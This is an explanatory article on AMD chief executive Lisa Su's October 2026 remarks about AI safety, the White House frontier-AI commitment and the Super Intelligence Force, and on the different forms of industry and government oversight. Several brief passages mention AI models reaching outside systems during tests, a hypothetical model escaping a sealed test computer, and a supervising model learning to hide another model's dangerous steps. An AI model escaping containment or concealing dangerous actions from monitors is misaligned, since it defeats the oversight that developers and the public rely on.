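# Lisa Su's October 2026 remarks on AI safety and industry self-regulation

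## Lisa Su, AMD and the forms of AI oversight

On 6 October 2026 Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chipmaker AMD, told reporters in Taipei that AI companies should work together on safety. Stan (2026) covered the remark for the news site The Next Web in *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply*, under a headline saying Su believes AI "should police itself". Reporters quoted her on cooperation but not on policing, so it is unclear whether she was defending self-regulation or only asking competitors to help one another.

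### Su and her company

Su was born in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMDスーCEOが“帰国” 鴻海など幹部と面会 「台湾は半導体供給網にとり絶対的に重要」* (2026), a Japanese-language report on her visit there. She is an electrical engineer who has run AMD since 2014 and now also chairs its board.

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors. Its central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run operating systems and ordinary programs, compete with Intel's. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) compete with Nvidia's, and AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026), a Reuters story, ranks AMD as Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs for AI. AMD owns no large chip factories. 吳's *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要* (2026), a story for Taiwan's Central News Agency, reports that Su described this to reporters as an "asset-light" business, in which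 partners such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make and package the chips AMD designs.

The most important products here are AI accelerators, which are chips, usually GPUs or similar designs, that speed up the training and running of AI models. A modern AI model consists of a large collection of numbers, called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by tables of these numbers, layer after layer. Training repeats this process over enormous quantities of data and adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce errors. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so many can be done at the same time. A GPU suits this work because it has thousands of simple units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, while a CPU has a limited number of powerful cores that work through varied instructions. The speed is then often limited by how fast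 the numbers can reach the GPU's units, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. A shortage of memory can therefore delay AMD's shipments just as a shortage of processors can.

AMD also sells complete racks. Its Helios system combines GPUs, CPUs, networking and AMD's own software, as AMD (2026) explained when it announced its Taiwan investments in May. Su said in Taipei that Helios had been shipping since the third quarter.

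The buyers are mostly companies that run very large data centres. AMD has supply agreements with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which owns Facebook. It also has a smaller agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The visit of 6 October

Su's business in Taiwan took about a day. She landed on 5 October, according to 凤凰网's *AMD苏姿丰落地中国台湾会见供应链和客户* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, and was due in South Korea before the end of the 6th. She spent the morning in closed meetings with suppliers at the Mandarin Oriental hotel in Taipei, where a crowd of journalists waited, according to 吳's *超微蘇姿丰訪台密會台積電 證實在台百億美元投資將加碼* (2026). There she met senior people from Foxconn and Quanta, which build servers for other companies, and from Asus and Acer, which sell computers under their own names. The chairmen of Foxconn and Asus went to the hotel, according to 三立新聞網's *蘇姿丰快閃來台！聚焦台廠供應鏈產能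 鴻海、華碩董座親赴會談*, a Taiwanese broadcaster's report. In the afternoon Su travelled to Hsinchu, south-west of Taipei, to see TSMC.

Su answered reporters' questions around midday at the hotel entrance. They asked about chip supply, a possible conflict in the Taiwan Strait, a possible TSMC investment in Texas and talk of an AI bubble. Newtalk's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發 蘇姿丰：創新與安全可並行* (2026) reports that safety came up in the same exchange, along with the calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development. Her position on AI safety, as reported that day, comes from a few spoken answers during a trip about something else.

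### Chips, money and World Labs

Most of the coverage was about supply instead. Su said AMD had raised its output during 2026 but demand still exceeded it. "We're going to substantially increase our supply in 2027," AsiaOne quoted her as saying. AMD is short of advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the chips; advanced packaging, which joins several chips and their memory into one working unit; and the substrates on which the finished unit sits. Memory was the reason Su went on to South Korea, where she met SK Hynix and Samsung the next day, according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026).

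Because of the shortage, AMD now discusses the next three to five years with its suppliers, whereas it used to plan one or two years ahead, Su said, as 吳 reported. Some large technology companies have begun to consider building their own chip factories, but Su said AMD will not do so and will keep working with its partners.

Reports of AMD's planned investment in Taiwan differ. In May, AMD announced that it would invest more than $10 billion across its Taiwanese suppliers and partners, much of it for advanced packaging. Stan wrote that Su repeated this pledge in October, and MarketWatch also treated it as a restatement. 吳 reported that the programme was on schedule and that Su said AMD was "increasing that number", though she gave no new total. That account is the better guide because it quotes her original English. 凤凰网 put the original pledge at 10 billion New Taiwan dollars, about a thirtieth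 of the actual figure.

Investors had already responded to the demand, and AMD's market value passed $1 trillion in September. By early October, its share price had more than tripled since the start of the year. According to 凤凰网's *苏姿丰：AI芯片需求非常旺盛，AMD将持续大幅扩产* (2026), AMD's shares rose in September partly because Meta's launch of Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, made investors keener on the CPU makers AMD and Intel.

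A week before the trip, AMD had also agreed to buy World Labs, a two-year-old start-up, for a reported $8.2 billion in AMD shares. *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026) ranked it as AMD's second-largest acquisition. World Labs builds "world models", AI systems that learn from video and similar data how objects sit and move in three-dimensional space. The hope is that they will help run robots and self-driving cars. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the start-up, created ImageNet, the huge collection of images that helped make modern image recognition possible. Oreskovic (2026) reported in Fortune, in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, that she is to become AMD's chief scientist and report to Su. AMD expected the deal to close by the end of 2026 if regulators approved it.

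Asked in Taipei about the purchase of World Labs, Su said AMD was innovating at every level, from hardware to models. The purchase has some bearing on her safety remark, because rules for model developers will also affect part of AMD's own business once it owns World Labs. A company that only sells chips can discuss such rules as a supplier, with its customers' interests in mind.

### Five forms of oversight

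Writers on AI use "self-policing" and "self-regulation" loosely. Tom's Hardware reported a pledge by executives of Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies under the headline *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, Wheeler argues that industry self-regulation is not enough. Either term could describe a firm following its own handbook, a trade body with the power to expel members, or a promise to a president. These arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and what happens to companies that do not.

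| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation by one company | The company | Its own staff, or an auditor it hires | Whatever its managers decide; perhaps bad publicity |
| Self-regulation by an industry | A trade association or other joint body | That body, or the members themselves | A warning, loss of a label or expulsion |
| Voluntary commitment to a government | The companies and the government, usually by negotiation | Often nobody with formal powers; sometimes officials or outside auditors | No penalty of its own; embarrassment, loss of official goodwill, perhaps a new law |
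| Co-regulation | Industry, with a public authority's approval | An industry body, with the authority behind it | Industry sanctions first, then legal ones |
| Statutory regulation | A legislature, often with a regulator filling in the detail | A public authority | Fines, orders, loss of a licence or prosecution |

A supermarket regulates itself when it refuses to sell energy drinks to under-16s even though no law forbids the sale. Head office writes the rule, and store managers make sure cashiers follow it. If sales suffer, head office can drop the rule the next morning. The AI counterpart is a laboratory's own policy on when a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, is too dangerous to release. Such a policy can be strict, and the people who wrote it may know the technology better than any official does. But the company that would lose money by following the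 policy can also change it.

The American film industry regulates itself through ratings. The Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, runs a board that rates films, and participating cinemas turn children away from those rated for adults. No law requires directors to submit their films, but they have a reason to, because many cinemas may refuse to show an unrated film. An AI industry body would need similar leverage over its members and over companies that never joined, or the most careless developers could avoid its rules by staying out.

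The safety agreement that technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment to a government. British food manufacturers have worked for years under the same kind of commitment, towards targets for salt in bread, soup and other products. The British government publishes the targets after talking to the companies, and officials report on progress, but a baker that misses the target pays no fine. Companies keep such commitments mostly because of what the government might do next. That pressure can be strong, but it weakens when ministers are not ready to legislate.

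A company's public promise can have legal consequences even if no statute required it, which qualifies the phrase "no penalty of its own" in the table. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their own practices, and a published safety promise may count as a statement about those practices. The offence is the deception, so a company that openly withdrew its promise would be much harder to pursue.

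Under co-regulation, the industry does much of the work, backed by a public authority. In Britain, an industry committee writes the code for television advertising, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, has to approve it. The Advertising Standards Authority, funded by a levy on advertising, handles complaints and can order an advertisement off the air. If a broadcaster keeps showing it, the case can go to Ofcom, which can fine the broadcaster or take away its licence. Most cases never reach Ofcom, but everyone involved knows they could. The film ratings system may look similar in its daily work, but it has no equivalent of Ofcom.

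Restaurant hygiene is a simple example of statutory regulation. The law sets the standard, an inspector visits the kitchen, and a bad enough kitchen has to close even if the owner never agreed to the rules. For AI, Stan pointed to the European Commission, which has been able to fine providers of AI models since 2 August 2026.

Real arrangements often mix these forms. For example, a law may require a company to write a safety policy but leave the contents largely to the company. Outside auditors can appear in any of the five forms, so their presence doesn't show which one is in force. AsiaOne reported that the companies at the White House agreed to work with "independent auditors". That may change who checks the companies, but if nobody can make a company correct the faults the auditors find, the arrangement is still a voluntary commitment.

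Reporters quoted Su as asking for cooperation, which is not one of the five forms of oversight. Competing laboratories can share what they learn about dangerous model behaviour under a voluntary pledge or a strict statute, and a company can regulate itself without talking to its rivals. Someone who calls for cooperation has not said who should write the rules or what should happen to a company that breaks them.

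## What Su said in Taipei and what the headline added

Bloomberg, Reuters and Taiwan's Central News Agency appear to have reported Su's answers first-hand. Stan's article in The Next Web credited Bloomberg. 凤凰网 carried a report by Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, which matches Stan's so closely that it probably came from Bloomberg too. Where the accounts disagree, these two should probably count as one source, since both seem to depend on the same Bloomberg reporter. AsiaOne published the Reuters story, and Newtalk published the Central News Agency's.

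Su seems to have spoken English, because 吳's Central News Agency report on the supply questions includes English phrases such as "absolutely critical" beside the Chinese. But the fullest account of her safety answers is in Chinese, so many of them can only be given here by translating them back into English. No recording or transcript has surfaced.

### Her answers, one by one

Of the four stories, only Newtalk's links her safety remarks to what reporters had raised. The reporters told her that work on some AI models seemed to have hit a bottleneck and that people had begun to ask whether the industry was a bubble. She replied, "I don't really believe that," which the agency printed in English.

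She went on to say that AI was useful to the whole world and could help solve many kinds of problems. Stan and AsiaOne both quote her in English as saying that AI is, or could be, "incredibly good for the world". According to Newtalk, she then cautioned that companies have to be aware of the harm any new technology might do, so there was plenty of work to do on safety as well as on innovation. Reuters paraphrased this caution more briefly, writing that companies "must remain mindful of risks".

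Su then said that the most important part is that "we work together as an ecosystem", which is the remark Stan built on. 凤凰网 includes the sentence before it, which in translation reads "we still have some work to do" on safety and innovation. That sentence changes the meaning a little, because it makes cooperation the most important part of the unfinished work and leaves room for other parts. Stan did not quote it, and without it cooperation looks like Su's whole plan for governing AI.

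Su said she wanted AI to be both very capable and very safe. 凤凰网 quotes her in translation, while Newtalk paraphrases the remark and adds that she wanted companies to learn from one another.

The conversation then turned to calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI for slower development. Su answered that a company introducing a new technology has to bring it to market quickly and make it safe, and that it can do both at once. She said that competition was still fierce and that companies had to work together on safety while innovating as fast as they could.

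Newtalk introduces Su's last remarks on the subject by mentioning the American government's role in governing and regulating AI, and the Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's new AI body. Su said she had attended the White House AI summit the week before and called it an important step for the industry. She said AI and superintelligence were an extremely powerful technology, so coordination among the leading companies mattered as much as continued development. She expected the Force to help with that coordination.

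"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person, but Su may have been using it as the Trump administration's name for AI in general. She had just come from the summit, where Trump said he would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in government documents, as Newtalk reported at the time.

The table below sorts her remarks by the form in which they reached print.

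| Remark | Quoted in English | Quoted in Chinese translation | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the world | Stan, AsiaOne | 凤凰网 | Newtalk |
| "I don't really believe that" | Newtalk | Newtalk | None |
| AI will not harm people as some fear | None | None | Stan, 凤凰网 |
| Companies should keep the risks in mind | None | None | AsiaOne, Newtalk |
| Work remains on safety and innovation | None | 凤凰网 | Newtalk |
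| Companies should work together | Stan | 凤凰网, Newtalk | AsiaOne |
| AI should be both very capable and very safe | None | 凤凰网 | Newtalk |
| Companies can pursue safety and speed together | None | Newtalk | Newtalk |
| Leading companies should coordinate | None | None | 凤凰网, AsiaOne, Newtalk |
| The summit or the Force is an important step | None | None | All four |

Her own English on the subject comes to three phrases, sixteen words in all. None of them mentions policing, regulation, rules or law.

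### What she did not believe

Stan wrote that Su "does not believe it will harm people", as others in the industry have suggested AI might. Newtalk reported instead that she does not believe progress has stalled or that the industry is a bubble. The difference matters because someone who thinks AI companies are sound investments could still want a great deal of oversight, whereas someone who thinks AI is harmless has no reason to want any.

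The two versions seem to describe the same answer. In both, Su says how good AI is for the world, then turns to the remaining work, then to the ecosystem. 凤凰网 also places the "good for the world" remark directly after a passage on investors' worries about overcapacity, debt and regulation, which is close to the bubble question in Newtalk. So the question was probably at least partly about the industry's prospects.

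But it is odd that Su moved so quickly to possible harm and safety if reporters had asked only about a bubble. The question may have combined several worries, and each reporter may have taken "that" to refer to a different one. "Stalled" may also have referred to models that companies were holding back. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, as Kinnard reported in *'We can't stifle it'* (2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried. One listener could have taken a question about that decision to be about slow progress, while another took it to be about danger. This is a guess, and Su may just as well have said another sentence about harm that only Bloomberg used.

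Newtalk's report deserves more weight on what the five English words meant because it is the only one that gives both the question and the reply. The claim that Su does not expect AI to harm people comes from a paraphrase, probably Bloomberg's, and nobody has printed her actual words.

Even if the paraphrase is accurate, Su may still see danger in AI. 凤凰网 reports that she did not think AI would hurt people in the way some fear, but still wanted the industry to cooperate more closely to make sure it doesn't. Stan reports the two points separately, so readers do not learn that the cooperation is meant to prevent the harm. Reuters and the Central News Agency, in separate reports, each say that Su warned about risks. She seems to have been saying that AI will turn out well if companies do the necessary work, which is optimistic but does not settle who should make them do it.

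### Which step was important

The accounts also differ on what Su praised. Stan and 凤凰网 report that she called the Super Intelligence Force an important step, while AsiaOne and Newtalk report that she used the phrase about the White House summit. If Stan and 凤凰网 both relied on Bloomberg, there are two first-hand reports that she praised the summit and one that she praised the Force.

Su could easily have been talking about both the Force and the summit, since they came up together and were parts of the same White House effort. The Force consists of government officials, while the summit was a lunch for company executives at which Trump promoted self-regulation. Calling the summit an important step would therefore put her closer to the position in the headline than saying the same of the Force.

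Newtalk separately reports that she thought the Force, a government body, would be useful because it would help companies coordinate. Nobody reports that she asked it to inspect or punish companies.

### Does the headline hold up?

The full headline in The Next Web, "AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply, and that AI should police itself", attributes both claims to Su. Several reporters quoted her on demand outrunning supply. None of the four accounts quotes or paraphrases her as saying that AI, or the AI industry, should police itself, and none reports that she opposed regulation.

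Stan's article is more careful than its headline. The summary says that Su urged the industry to work together "rather than naming any regulator", which fairly describes the reports. But the body goes further: "What she proposes instead of rules is cooperation." Stan does not attribute this sentence to Su, and "instead of" is the reporter's inference. Su proposed cooperation and did not mention rules, but the sentence implies that she chose one over the other.

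Suppose a fire chief, asked about house fires, says the most important thing is for neighbours to look out for one another. A headline saying the chief wants neighbours instead of building codes would be unfair, since the chief may take the codes for granted. But if someone had just asked about building codes, the answer would start to look evasive.

Something like that may have happened in Taipei, and it is the best argument for the headline. According to Newtalk, the government's role in regulating AI came up, and Su responded by talking about coordination among leading companies. Newtalk doesn't give a question, so a reporter may not have asked her directly about regulation. But she had a chance to say that governments should set binding rules, and no report says she did. She also praised either a summit at which companies made voluntary promises or a body that, according to Stan, has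 no statutory authority. If she wanted strict laws, she would probably have chosen a different example of progress.

On the other hand, someone who wanted the industry left to itself would be unlikely to welcome a group of officials. Stan notes that one of the Force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and runs its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The summit's accord also left room for regulation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Their list of signatories does not include Su, but she could fully support the accord and still want a law later.

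Su named no regulator, but she also named no industry code, auditor or trade body, so her silence counts against the headline as much as for it. A few answers at a hotel door are a poor basis for inferring a considered view of what the law should be.

The headline therefore goes further than the evidence supports. We can reasonably conclude that Su likes the idea of leading companies coordinating with the White House's encouragement, and that she did not ask for legislation in Taipei. Her remarks there don't show whether she would oppose it. Bloomberg's wording was safer. The web address of the story Stan linked to includes the phrase "urges AI firms to cooperate".

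### Where the phrase probably came from

Trump had already put the language of self-policing in the news. After the lunch on 29 September, he told reporters that the executives "understand that they have to self-police". He also said there had been widespread agreement on "self-regulation", according to Kinnard. Similar wording appeared in headlines over the next day. Oman Observer's *At White House, Trump asks AI titans to police themselves* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, used almost the same verb phrase that The Next Web later used for Su. The Next Web's own report on the lunch, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), described Trump as backing self-regulation by the industry.

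Newtalk reported that Su was one of the 31 guests and one of only two women, the other being Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It also reported that Trump wanted the industry to regulate itself and did not want to rely on government rules. Stan's article attributed nearly the same position to Su a week later.

A writer or editor could easily have connected the two, because Su attended a meeting about self-policing, then praised the meeting or the body that came out of it, and then asked companies to work together. But Trump's summary of the lunch doesn't show what Su thought. He was speaking for the executives when he said what they understood, and they did not all agree. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Amodei said at the same event that the way to deal with AI's risks was "still under discussion".

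The headline also suits the contrast Stan draws next. After Su's call for cooperation, the article turns to Europe, where the Commission can already fine AI companies, and to Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, who said in September that self-regulation does not work. The contrast is sharper if Su favors self-regulation. If she only wanted companies to share what they know about safety, she and Sánchez might have little to disagree about.

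### Companies or machines?

"AI should police itself" can also mean that AI systems should supervise other AI systems. Developers already do this. For example, a company may have one model read a log of everything a second model did during a task and flag any step that looks dangerous, so that an employee can check it. The method is attractive because AI systems now produce far more work than people can read. It can fail if the supervising model makes the same mistakes as the model it watches, or learns to hide that model's dangerous steps.

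Su's remarks in Taipei do not concern this method. Her "we" refers to people and companies, and both Reuters and the Central News Agency report that she spoke about coordination among leading firms. She had also used "ecosystem" to refer to businesses before. At the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2024, she said that large companies "in the AI ecosystem have a responsibility", according to PC Gamer's *If you're worried about what AI will do*.

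Her other remarks give a little more reason to doubt that she would put machines in charge. In June 2026 she said that AI cannot decide which problems are worth solving, according to *La jefa de AMD pide cautela con la IA* (Erard, 2026), an article on the Spanish-language technology site Hipertextual. This is weak evidence, because choosing a worthwhile problem is much harder than spotting a forbidden action in a log, and someone could easily trust AI to do only the second.

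Stan's article does not discuss AI supervising AI either, so "AI" in the headline almost certainly means the AI industry. Someone who reads only the headline cannot know this. "AI companies should police themselves" would have removed the ambiguity, but it would still have attributed to Su a view that no one reported her expressing.

### Other coverage and the aftermath

Among the outlets that covered the visit, The Next Web was unusual in putting self-policing in a headline. The Central News Agency published several stories from the same day. Newtalk republished the one on safety under a headline saying that innovation and safety can go together, which is close to what Su is reported to have said. *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026), from the agency's English service, Focus Taiwan, led with the investment. The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 focused on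 Su's admiration for Fei-Fei Li, whose company AMD had just agreed to buy, and its headline quoted Su calling herself a fan.

Technology and financial sites mostly led with chips, as in TechSpot's *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* (2026). MarketWatch wrote on 7 October that Su's confidence about demand might reassure investors.

No correction or clarification from Su or AMD had been found by early December 2026, although a short statement to a single outlet would be easy to miss.

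## The White House agreement and the Super Intelligence Force

Su called either the White House summit or the Super Intelligence Force an important step. On 29 September 2026, President Trump met technology executives at the White House, and six of them signed a safety agreement. On 4 October, he announced the Force, a group of officials who will deal with the AI industry on the government's behalf. Because Congress created neither, they give no one new legal power over AMD or any other company.

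### The meeting of 29 September

Su attended alongside several of AMD's biggest customers and its main rival. *Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026) lists Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Hock Tan of the chip designer Broadcom also came. In the months before the summit, models from three of these companies had reached outside systems during tests, and some developers had begun asking for a slower pace.

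Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

According to Kumar, the meeting covered safety but also data centres and their electricity demand, and Trump repeated his support for building more of them. They use AMD's accelerators, so Su had a commercial reason to like the meeting regardless of her view of the agreement. But Newtalk reported her praise in the context of safety and coordination, so data centres were probably not her main concern.

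Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which put his new name for AI into official use. He published the agreement on Truth Social, his social network, as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some reporters counted one page and others two because the second page holds the signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

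### The four layers

Much of the agreement's text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI. The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models also promise four "layers of controls and audits".

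| Layer | What the company promises | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry; to stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and which results are too dangerous |
| Internal checking team | To give a team the power to make sure the controls work and faults get fixed | How large, senior and independent the team is |
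| Outside evaluation | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Which auditor to use, how often, and with how much access |
| Board-level review | To have an independent committee of directors receive reports from everyone above and see that faults get fixed | How much to tell anyone outside |

Banks have long worked in a similar way. Lending staff follow limits, a separate risk team checks that they do, outside accountants examine the books, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. The committee matters because the chief executive has the most to lose and could overrule an auditor who reported to no one else.

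Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can escape from a sealed test computer. Under the agreement, the engineers' monitoring should detect the escape, and the internal team should check that the monitoring worked and that someone closed the gap. An outside evaluator should assess the whole system, and the directors should hear about the problem. As reported, the agreement does not require the developer to postpone the release.

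It also sets a modest test for the evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so its controls could pass the test and still be inadequate. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write updated standards and best practices, which could eventually define what controls are adequate. Until those standards exist, an evaluator can only check each company against its own plan.

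### Auditors, publication and breaches

Each company picks the independent auditor it will "partner" with under the Joint Commitment, and no official or industry body has to approve the choice. That alone is not a serious fault, since companies listed on the American stock market also choose their financial auditors. But those auditors must register with a federal oversight board that inspects their work, follow accounting and auditing standards that the client did not write, and sign an opinion that investors can read. Auditors under the Joint Commitment have no comparable oversight, outside standards or published opinion to support their work, and they depend on the AI developer for access to the model.

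The reported text does not require companies to publish anything, and the auditor's findings go to the committee of directors. Yet the signatories wrote that the four layers would give confidence to customers and the public as well as to the companies. The public cannot tell whether an auditor found any faults, or how many, unless the company chooses to reveal it. Some state laws require developers to publish safety information, whether or not they signed the agreement.

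*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found that nobody had announced a way to enforce the promises. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) adds that the agreement has no timeline. That may matter as much as the lack of penalties, because a signatory that still has no outside auditor a year later will not clearly have broken its word if it never said when it would hire one.

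The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still pursue a company that falsely told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls. A company that hired a weak auditor but made no claims would face much less risk of FTC action.

### Six signatures, none of them AMD's

The signatories were Pichai (Alphabet's Google), Amodei (Anthropic), Zuckerberg (Meta), Brockman (OpenAI), Huang (Nvidia), and Musk, for his AI company, which reports call either xAI or SpaceXAI. Su did not sign. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) still counted six signatory companies on 13 October in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, and no later signature by AMD is known.

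Nobody has reported whether the White House asked AMD to sign. The most likely explanation for its absence is that the promises are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas AMD mainly sells the chips that other companies train them on. Nvidia, also a chipmaker, did sign, but it develops and releases its own AI models too. Buying World Labs will bring AMD closer to Nvidia's position, although world models may not count as frontier models, a term the reported text does not define.

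If Su was praising the summit in Taipei, she was praising promises that placed no obligations on AMD. She may have meant it, and she might sign if asked. But her approval is weaker evidence of what AMD would accept than a signature would have been.

### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He also compared it to a constitution, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Unlike a constitution, however, the agreement is not enforceable in court.

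According to Duball, he justified leaving the job to the companies by saying it was "very hard" for somebody to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex. He has a point, since a developer has the model, its training records and the people who built it, and a government inspector starts with none of them. But the agreement's outside evaluation is based on the assumption that an independent expert can do the job if the company cooperates. An inspector with the same expertise and access could do it too. Governments may struggle to hire enough such people because of pay and the numbers needed, but the complexity of the models doesn't make government inspection impossible.

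Trump added that when people use AI for harm, "we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies might well catch a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, but they are less suited to dealing with a developer that tested the model carelessly, which is the problem the four layers address.

The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg called the agreement a start and said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slower development, also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took him to be treating the matter as settled. The agreement allows for later laws, but the signatories can accept this without agreeing on the laws' timing or content.

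Outside opinion was also divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered. Cato's approval is unsurprising because it usually favours less regulation.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, was much more critical. He told the broadcaster NPR, as Duball reports, that "the only way" to reduce the risks was legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers. His argument is about developers' incentives. A developer that releases a powerful model first may win customers worth billions, while other people suffer much of the damage from an unsafe release. Reports to a board do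 little to change that, because directors answer to shareholders who also profit from releasing first.

Pascal is probably right about the incentives, but "the only way" is too strong. Directors will find it harder to plead ignorance in court once an auditor has warned them about a fault, so the four layers could strengthen existing liability. That liability is not negligible. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over one of the recent incidents, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

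The threat of a federal law to back up these promises was weak. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI and called consensus "elusive". Supporters of the agreement can reply that the deadlock makes it more valuable, because the realistic alternative in the autumn of 2026 was no federal arrangement. That is a fair defence of signing it, but it gives little reason to expect that a company will keep its promises when doing so becomes expensive.

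The companies made the Joint Commitment voluntarily to a government, but most of it consists of promises by each company to regulate itself. Basu describes it as formal self-regulation by the industry, which fits the promise to meet and write standards better than the rest. The companies have not set up a joint body that could inspect or expel members.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's plans for a government body changed quickly. Around the time of the meeting he proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, according to Kumar, but named no members. On 1 October he told Axios that he would appoint an AI "czar" within three or four days. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force in a post on Truth Social.

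Stan names four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office

Reports differ on who leads the Force. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, names Clayton as its leader. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names both Clayton and Ferguson as leaders and lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks as members.

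That makes eight people. The Force may be the ten-member board under a new name, or the board may still be to come. No report connects the two. The difference matters because the board was meant to oversee safety, a job nobody has given the Force, and could have included scientists or other people from outside the administration.

The Force's first task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Su reportedly hoped that it would help the leading companies coordinate with one another, but under the Joint Commitment the companies do that themselves in their regular meetings. The Force could still help by bringing them together, but Su seems to have expected more of it than is in its published description.

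The other task is a report, due within 120 days, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. This may be the more important task, because if officials conclude that the government is responsible for preventing certain accidents, they would find it awkward to leave all the checking to the companies. They could also conclude that the government has little responsibility.

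According to Stan, the Force has "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government", and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A president does not need permission from Congress to ask officials to work together, and can end the arrangement just as easily. The Force itself cannot fine a developer, enter its premises or block a model.

But its members have powers of their own. Ferguson's agency can demand documents from companies and sue them, and the Pentagon can stop buying from a supplier it distrusts. Congress gave them these powers for other purposes, so it would be hard to use them to impose a general AI safety rule. Even so, a company is unlikely to ignore a voluntary request from officials with such powers.

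For now the Force can advise, persuade and gather information. It neither writes rules for companies nor checks whether they follow them, so it does not yet belong to any of the five forms of oversight. It would move towards co-regulation if Congress let it approve standards written by the signatories and act against companies that ignored them.

### When competitors coordinate

Antitrust law limits how companies can answer Su's call to "work together," because many of the companies she has in mind are rivals, as are AMD and Nvidia. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department and the FTC enforce this ban, and state attorneys general and injured businesses can also sue.

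The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If OpenAI warns Anthropic that a certain trick makes models ignore their safety training, both companies' products get safer and customers lose nothing. The two federal agencies took a similar view in 2014, saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

Common safety standards are usually lawful too, but the companies that write them may be tempted to use them to exclude a competitor. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. Large AI developers could get the same result less openly by adopting a testing procedure that only a company with hundreds of safety staff could afford. A small developer would then struggle to show that the rule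 was meant to keep it out, because the rule might also make models safer.

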